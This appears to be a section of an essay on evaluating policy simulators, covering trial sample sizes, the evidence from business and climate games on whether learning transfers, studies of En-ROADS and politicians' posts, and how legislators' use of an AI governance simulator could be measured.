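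- A country has 200,000 advanced chips, buys 100,000 a year and loses 30% of its stock each year. Export controls freeze its purchases at 100,000. What happens to the stock? (It keeps growing, more and more slowly, toward about 333,000.)
- A country that is five months ahead of its rival slows its AI development by eight months, and the rival slows by four. How large is the lead now, and how little could the rival slow down before the lead disappeared? (One month. The lead disappears if the rival slows by three months.)

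The chip question has the same form as the one that half of World Climate's participants got wrong, and many people will assume that freezing purchases freezes the stock. After each answer, participants would rate their confidence and name the assumption the answer depends on most. The researchers would record urgency and intention separately and wouldn't count a rise in either as a success.

Participants should answer before they leave the room, because more than half of those in the climate studies returned no survey or an unusable one. A survey beforehand would show where each person started, but it might also give the questions away. Half of each group could skip it, which is close to what the World Climate researchers propose. The briefing group could use the simulator afterwards, as the Swiss researchers arranged with their game, so that nobody misses out.

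The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If d is 0.3, each group needs about 175 people.

That number is right only if people work alone. People in one session hear the same facilitator and the same clever question from the back row, so their answers resemble one another, and 25 of them provide less information than 25 strangers. The intra-session correlation measures this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from which session people attended. To allow for it, the researchers multiply the number of people by

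1 + (people per session − 1) × intra-session correlation

With 25 people per session and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.2, and each group needs about 385 people. The correlation is a guess, and a small pilot would give a better estimate. The table shows how session size changes the required sample, assuming a correlation of 0.05.

| People per session | Multiplier | People per group | Sessions per group |
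|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 175 | 175 |
| 12 | 1.55 | about 270 | 23 |
| 25 | 2.2 | about 385 | 16 |
| 50 | 3.45 | about 605 | 13 |

With 12 people per session, the usual size of a tabletop exercise, the trial would take about 46 sessions and 550 people. RAND's 26 games drew between 260 and 420 people in a little over a year. A large think tank could therefore run the trial, but it would be a major project for the volunteers who built the model for pausing AI. A playground that people use alone is much cheaper to test, and its builders could start there.

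A third group would help explain a positive result. Its members would write down what they expect each policy to do, then see the answer on a printed graph instead of using a simulator. If they did as well as the simulator group, the benefit would come from making a prediction and finding it wrong, which a briefer can arrange on paper. This group would need as many people as each of the others.

Planning for a difference of 0.3 may also be optimistic. World Climate's gain of 0.35 on accumulation was a gain over learning nothing new, whereas this trial's comparison group would have had a good briefing. If the briefing alone produced a gain of 0.2, the simulator's advantage would be only 0.15. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, to about 700 per group working alone or 1,540 in sessions of 25. A trial with 385 people per group that found no significant difference could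 still have missed a small advantage. A legislature would then have to decide whether an advantage that small would be worth the cost of building the simulator and training people to run it.

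## Does the learning last and carry over to real decisions?

A legislature that pays for a simulator wants better laws, and a high score at the end of a session doesn't show that it will get them. A state senator's aide might learn to choose compute thresholds that work in the tool. She might also be able to explain why a fixed threshold stops covering dangerous models. Three months later, she might notice the same weakness in a bill on another subject, and then get the bill changed. Noticing it would be transfer, which is called near if the new problem looks like the old one and far if it doesn't. People can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. Most of the evidence comes from business games and climate workshops, so it applies to AI governance only by analogy.

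### Playing well and explaining why

Management schools have long used the beer distribution game to show how badly people handle delays. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each orders beer from the next in line, and deliveries take weeks.

Suppose a shop's customers permanently raise their beer orders from 4 cases a week to 8, and deliveries take four weeks. The shop's stock falls by 4 cases a week until bigger deliveries arrive, so the shopkeeper needs 16 extra cases in total. If he orders 8 cases each week plus his current shortage, forgetting the beer already on its way, he will order 56 extra cases and end up with 40 too many. The wholesaler will see the shop's orders climb from 4 to 24 a week and then stop, although customers never wanted more than 8. An AI agency could make the same mistake with its backlog of safety reviews. If new examiners need a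 year's training, the backlog keeps growing while they train, and the agency keeps hiring without counting the examiners already in training.

*Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Decision-Making and ILEs* (Qudrat-Ullah, 2015) reviews more than 40 experiments on dynamic decision-making. In the beer game experiments, longer delays and stronger reinforcing feedback made players do worse. The review also describes a result, reproduced by several teams, in which practice made people better at controlling a simulated system but no better at answering questions about it, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control.

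Performance in a simulation and understanding of it sometimes go together. Bakken (1989), in *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure*, compared players' results in an economic game with the reports they wrote afterwards, and found that those who scored better also understood more. The high scorers worried about the future state of the system, which the low scorers seldom mentioned. Perhaps nobody could do well in that game by intuition alone because it required planning ahead.

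A simulator's own score is weak evidence of understanding, especially if players can start again. In *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, a 2017 experiment, cybersecurity professionals and graduate students chose how to invest in a company's defences over five simulated years, and could then reset the game and replay it. A player who discovers on the fifth attempt that early spending pays off has learned something useful, but may not be able to explain the reason to a committee. Researchers can check players' understanding during the game, as in *Thought Bubbles* (2023), where they interrupt play at intervals and prompt players to reveal their mental models.

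Understanding does seem to help people perform better in simulators. Gary and Wood's *Unpacking Mental Models through Lab Experiments* describes 63 MBA students who managed a simulated product launch through nine runs of 40 decisions each. Students whose knowledge of causes and effects was one standard deviation better performed 22 to 40% better. Gary and Wood's *Mental models, decision rules, and performance heterogeneity* reports that they didn't need to understand the whole business, because accurate knowledge of the key principles was enough. This is encouraging for short sessions with officials.

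The students played their last three runs weeks after the others. The gap was fifteen weeks by that account, but *Mental Models, Decision Making, and Performance in Complex Tasks* (Gary and Wood, 2005), which seems to describe the same experiment, reports ten. The students apparently kept their habits over the gap, since the importance they gave to each piece of information stopped changing after the fourth run. But many of these habits were bad. The typical player expanded too fast and then crashed, as real companies had done, so after a short session users may keep whatever rule they happened to settle on early.

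In another of their experiments, 69 graduate students ran a simulated company, and two of the three groups received a diagram of what caused what. Those two groups earned $249 million and $244 million on average, against $134 million for the group without one. One version of the diagram also showed delays, which raised students' scores on questions about delays from 0.30 to 0.42 but made little difference to earnings. The builders of the model for pausing AI call their causal diagram the real product, and this result gives them some support. It also suggests that a legislature should try a one-page diagram before paying for software.

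### A cricket team with the same structure

Researchers who study how people understand accumulation often show them a graph of how many customers enter and leave a shop each minute, and ask when the shop was fullest. Many well-educated people choose the minute when the most customers entered. The shop was actually fullest when departures overtook arrivals, because the number inside was still rising until then.

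Practice on a climate simulator reduces such errors, but *Experience in a Climate Microworld* points out a flaw in the evidence for this. In one experiment it discusses, the test used the same problem as the simulator. People who passed may have learned how emissions and absorption together change the amount of carbon dioxide, or may only have remembered what the numbers looked like. A test of the aide's understanding has the same flaw if it reuses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

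Gary and Wood avoided the problem by changing the story but keeping the structure. They had 96 students manage a simulated production team and then a simulated cricket team, apparently without telling them that the two simulations worked the same way. Halfway through the production simulation, one group began to face varied conditions while the other continued as before. The group with varied practice later did better in the cricket simulation. If the two groups were equal in size, the effect size was about 0.44, slightly larger than World Climate's gain on accumulation.

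Only 42% of the students noticed that the two simulations had the same structure. Among those who had varied practice, 52% noticed, compared with 31% of those who didn't. People can sometimes carry over a strategy without noticing a similarity, so the other 58% may still have learned something. But a legislator who doesn't see that a bill resembles last month's exercise is unlikely to mention the exercise in committee. Gonzalez, who studies decisions in changing systems, treats recognising a familiar kind of situation as a precondition for good decisions.

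Gary, Wood and Pillinger (2012) report in *Enhancing mental models, analogical transfer, and performance in strategic decision making* that varying the scenarios lowered performance in the short term but improved learning and transfer. Users of an AI simulator who work through fast algorithmic progress, slow progress and a rival that smuggles chips will probably leave less satisfied than users who master one scenario. If the builders judge sessions by feedback forms, they will choose the format that teaches less.

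Students who searched systematically, changing one thing at a time, also did better on the cricket team. A facilitator can easily encourage this habit. The emergency officials who tried the evacuation simulator did roughly the opposite, and seldom stopped to inspect the agents.

Discussing similar cases may also help. Bent Bakken built two games on one model, an oil-tanker market and a property market. In each, players order new ships or buildings during a boom and receive them after it ends. Players who started with the property game earned more in the tanker game than people who played only the tanker game, according to The Systems Thinker, a newsletter on system dynamics. These results were preliminary, and the first group had also had more practice at business games, which could explain the gain. More persuasively, when Bakken showed the tanker game to property professionals, they worked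 out in discussion that building delays drove both markets. A debrief for legislators could likewise end by asking where else they have seen a rule become less effective over time.

How much a debrief adds is harder to establish. Qudrat-Ullah found relatively few experiments that isolated the effect of the facilitator's support, and few of the 40 measured transfer. A summary of the wider research in *Decision making in Economics* (2020) reports that studies have found large, zero and negative transfer, and that several examples and prompts to reflect tend to help.

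Professional experience can make it harder to transfer lessons from a simulator. Qudrat-Ullah cites an experiment by Bakken and colleagues with People Express, an airline simulator, in which people without professional experience transferred insights markedly better than people with it. Perhaps the experienced managers paid more attention to details specific to airlines. The same could happen with former officials who know a lot about export licences and treat a chip simulator as a test of that knowledge.

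People can also transfer the wrong lesson. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* warns that a badly chosen analogy can lead to serious errors. Someone who learns from En-ROADS that taxing the source of emissions works better than subsidising alternatives might conclude that taxing chips must work better than funding safety research, though a climate model provides no evidence for that.

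### Actions months later

Outside the laboratory, researchers can follow people into their ordinary lives, but causes are harder to establish. Rooney-Varga and colleagues' 2025 follow-up of the Climate Action Simulation, published in *Communications Earth & Environment*, draws on data from over 1,200 participants, according to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025). Many of them took climate actions that they attributed to the session, and the effects lasted for months. Results were consistent across political values, which counts against the idea that the exercise works only on people who already agree with it.

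Climate Interactive concludes that the game "results in real-world climate action". It develops the simulator, and its executive director is one of the researchers. The summary also doesn't give a figure for "many" or the number of people who answered the later questions. If 1,200 people attended, 400 answered a follow-up survey and 240 of those reported an action, that would be 60% of respondents but could be as little as 20% of attendees. In the study of 949 leaders, only about a third returned both surveys.

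Attribution is a deeper problem, because participants can't know what they would have done without the session. Most World Climate participants already intended to act before the session, so many of them would have done something in the following months anyway. Asking them what they did because of the simulation invites them to credit it. It would be better to ask all participants what they had done since spring, without mentioning the simulation, and to ask the same question of people still waiting for their session.

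The actions also vary widely in size. *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?* reports on sessions with more than 1,500 leaders. Every interviewee intended to act, but their plans ranged from showing the model to others to setting up a $100 million fund for clean technology. Counting each plan as one action is therefore a poor measure of the effect on policy.

An earlier follow-up of World Climate, described by MIT Sloan, was even more selective. The researchers invited the 39 high school and college students whose sense of urgency had risen most, and interviewed 12 of them between two weeks and nine months later. Interviews like these can show how a session leads to action, but not how often it does.

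### What 140 politicians posted

Researchers on the same programme also studied policymakers' behaviour without relying on their memory of it. *The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* compares 1,678,502 posts on Twitter (now X) from 140 policymakers who had used En-ROADS and 447 who had not. Software sorted the posts by whether they dealt with the urgency and scale of climate change or with policies that En-ROADS shows to be effective. Participation was associated with significant increases in both kinds of post.

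Politicians who accept an invitation to a climate workshop may already care more about climate, and the researchers did find that participants tended to post more about it. To account for this in posts on urgency and scale, they also compared each politician with his or her own earlier record, which removes lasting differences such as party, and allowed for months when everybody posted more, for example during a heatwave. According to the abstract, the increase in posts on urgency and scale remained after these controls, but it makes no such claim for posts on policy.

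A control group of this kind can't remove differences that arise at the same time as the workshop. Suppose a state senator decides in March to sponsor a carbon-pricing bill, and because of the bill she attends an En-ROADS session in April and posts about carbon pricing in May. Her record before March looks like everyone else's, so the method would attribute her posts to the simulator. Voters can have a similar effect. ScienceBlog's *Politicians in areas with most climate risk tweet about it least* describes a study of 638 American politicians and more than a million posts, which found that how much politicians posted about climate followed their constituents' concern, not the climate risk in their areas.

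The research programme also produced a simpler comparison, which matched the 140 participants with 140 other politicians and looked at the three months before and after each session. Its estimates of the share of posts that concerned climate change are:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in a session | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Matched politicians who did not | 2.1% | 2.3% |

Participants started about 50% higher, and the gap narrowed slightly afterwards. The change could easily be due to chance, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real rise of up to 0.9 percentage points. Both analyses could be right if participants posted about climate no more than before but wrote more about urgency when they did. Still, a published paper needs to explain why the result appears under one reasonable method and not another. MIT Sloan's list of research on the simulators includes a 2024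 master's thesis that appears to be the larger analysis, but no journal article on it.

After the sessions, participants used more words about money, rewards and politics, and their average score for analytical language rose from 74 to 77. The analysis had no comparison group for these measures, and it treated 2,593 posts by 139 people as if they came from 2,593 different people, which makes small changes look more certain than they are. The software's scoring of analytical language is also odd. It gave 99 to a post saying that America's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement was starting that day and its return would start on election day. That post is a campaign message and gives no sign that its author understands climate policy.

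Posts show how politicians choose to present an issue. Meaghan Daly, who studies climate communication, says in CU Boulder's *Politicians talk climate change on X* (2026) that posts are more frequent and less polished than press releases. But staff write many of them, and a politician can post every week about the urgency of climate change and still vote against acting on it. *Can interactive simulation impact what policymakers say and do on climate?* describes the En-ROADS researchers' plan to study something closer to decisions by comparing policymakers' speeches, interviews and legislative work in the year before and the year after a workshop. By then, more than 120 members of Congress had taken part.

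### What to record in AI governance

Researchers studying AI governance simulators could collect the same kinds of records, starting before the first session instead of reconstructing them afterwards. Scorers who don't know who attended would check each document for specific signs of understanding.

| Record | What a scorer could look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments | A compute threshold with a review date, or duties on both developers and the companies that adapt their models | Rare, and party leaders and lobbyists shape them |
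| Hearing questions | Asking a witness which assumption a forecast depends on | Staff often write them |
| Written advice | A stated delay, a rival's likely response, and what would change the recommendation | Confidential, so offices must agree to share it |
| A new policy case after three months | Correct reasoning about a problem the session didn't cover | Participants know it is a test |

Amendments are the most convincing of these and the least practical. If 10% of offices would normally offer a relevant amendment in a session of Congress and the simulator doubled that share, researchers would need about 200 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 400 offices in total, and the House has only 435 members. Advice is easier to study because every office writes it and scorers can grade it on a scale. With one adviser from each office, researchers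 would need only about 63 offices per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

Memos written by agency officials may be even better evidence of whether the learning carries over, since Li and colleagues found that officials got the most from an evacuation simulator when the decision was theirs to make. A senator who learned a great deal may still vote with the party, so an unchanged vote isn't evidence that nothing was learned, although changing votes is what the legislature is paying for.

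The new policy case takes more thought, because it has to keep the structure of the lesson and lose the surface. Say the session taught why a fixed compute threshold wears out. Three cases, given three months later, would test how far that has travelled:

- A bill makes data centres register if they have more than 100,000 AI chips. Chips get faster every year. (The rule wears out, for nearly the same reason.)
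- A bill requires a licence for drones that weigh 20 kg or more. Today a drone has to weigh 80 kg to carry a dangerous load across a city, and better batteries halve that weight every three years. (The rule stops working after six years.)
- A bill puts safety duties on AI companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the industry is growing fast. (The rule covers more companies each year, not fewer.)

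People who have memorised "thresholds wear out" without learning why will get the revenue question wrong. If they get the drone question right, they have applied the lesson too broadly. Researchers can mix in cases about cost or civil rights so that participants don't guess which lesson to use.

To provide a comparison, half the offices could get their session in January and the other half in May, with all the records collected in April. The offices that wait should do another activity in January, because an interesting afternoon with colleagues may itself improve the next memo. In *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, a test of a climate story game, the comparison group played a placebo game. For legislative staff, the placebo could be a simulator on housing or ports. Some offices will ignore requests, so researchers should report how many did. *Email outreach attracts the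 US policymakers' attention to climate change* (Loria, Pugel and colleagues, 2025) found that common advocacy techniques did not increase policymakers' engagement with real messages.

This would measure the effect of one session on people who then have to rely on memory, but a legislature could use a simulator in other ways.

### Worth using without transfer

An aide who has the simulator open while she drafts doesn't need to remember its lessons three months later, but she does need to understand the subject well enough to notice a wrong answer. Engineers can rely on software for calculations they couldn't do unaided because that software has a record of being right. AI governance models have no such record, so the user's own understanding is the main protection against their errors. Dropping the goal of learning therefore makes the tool riskier.

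A simulator can help people find the source of a disagreement even if its forecasts are inaccurate and they later forget what they learned. Suppose the aide and a colleague from the other party each write down, before using the simulator, how many years a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will last and why. She says three years and he says ten. They enter his assumptions, then replace them with hers one at a time, and find that nearly the whole gap comes from how fast they expect algorithms to improve. They still don't know who is right, but they now know that they could write a rule that depends on measured algorithmic progress, and that compliance costs, which had taken up most of their meetings, weren't what divided them.

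The exercise based on *AI 2027* in which the players unplugged the world's servers worked in much the same way. Participants can benefit from each other's company as much as from the software. Leaders who used En-ROADS told interviewers that engaging with others made them feel part of a group able to make a difference, according to UMass Lowell. That feeling would be useful in a committee whose members seldom talk across party lines, even if they remember little about the model.

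A simulator can only help people find disagreements about things it models. Suppose two colleagues disagree because one thinks compute is a bad measure of danger. If the simulator assumes that more compute means more danger, they may spend an hour negotiating over the speed of algorithms and wrongly conclude that this is their main disagreement. A facilitator can reduce this risk by asking what would change each person's mind, and checking that the simulator has a control for it, before anyone starts using it.

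Researchers could test this use cheaply. Before and after the session, each participant writes a paragraph that states the other side's position and the main reason for it, and the other side marks it as fair or unfair. One group uses the simulator, and another uses a whiteboard with the same facilitator for the same amount of time. If the whiteboard group improves as much, the committee doesn't need to pay for a simulator, although participants would then have to do the arithmetic themselves.
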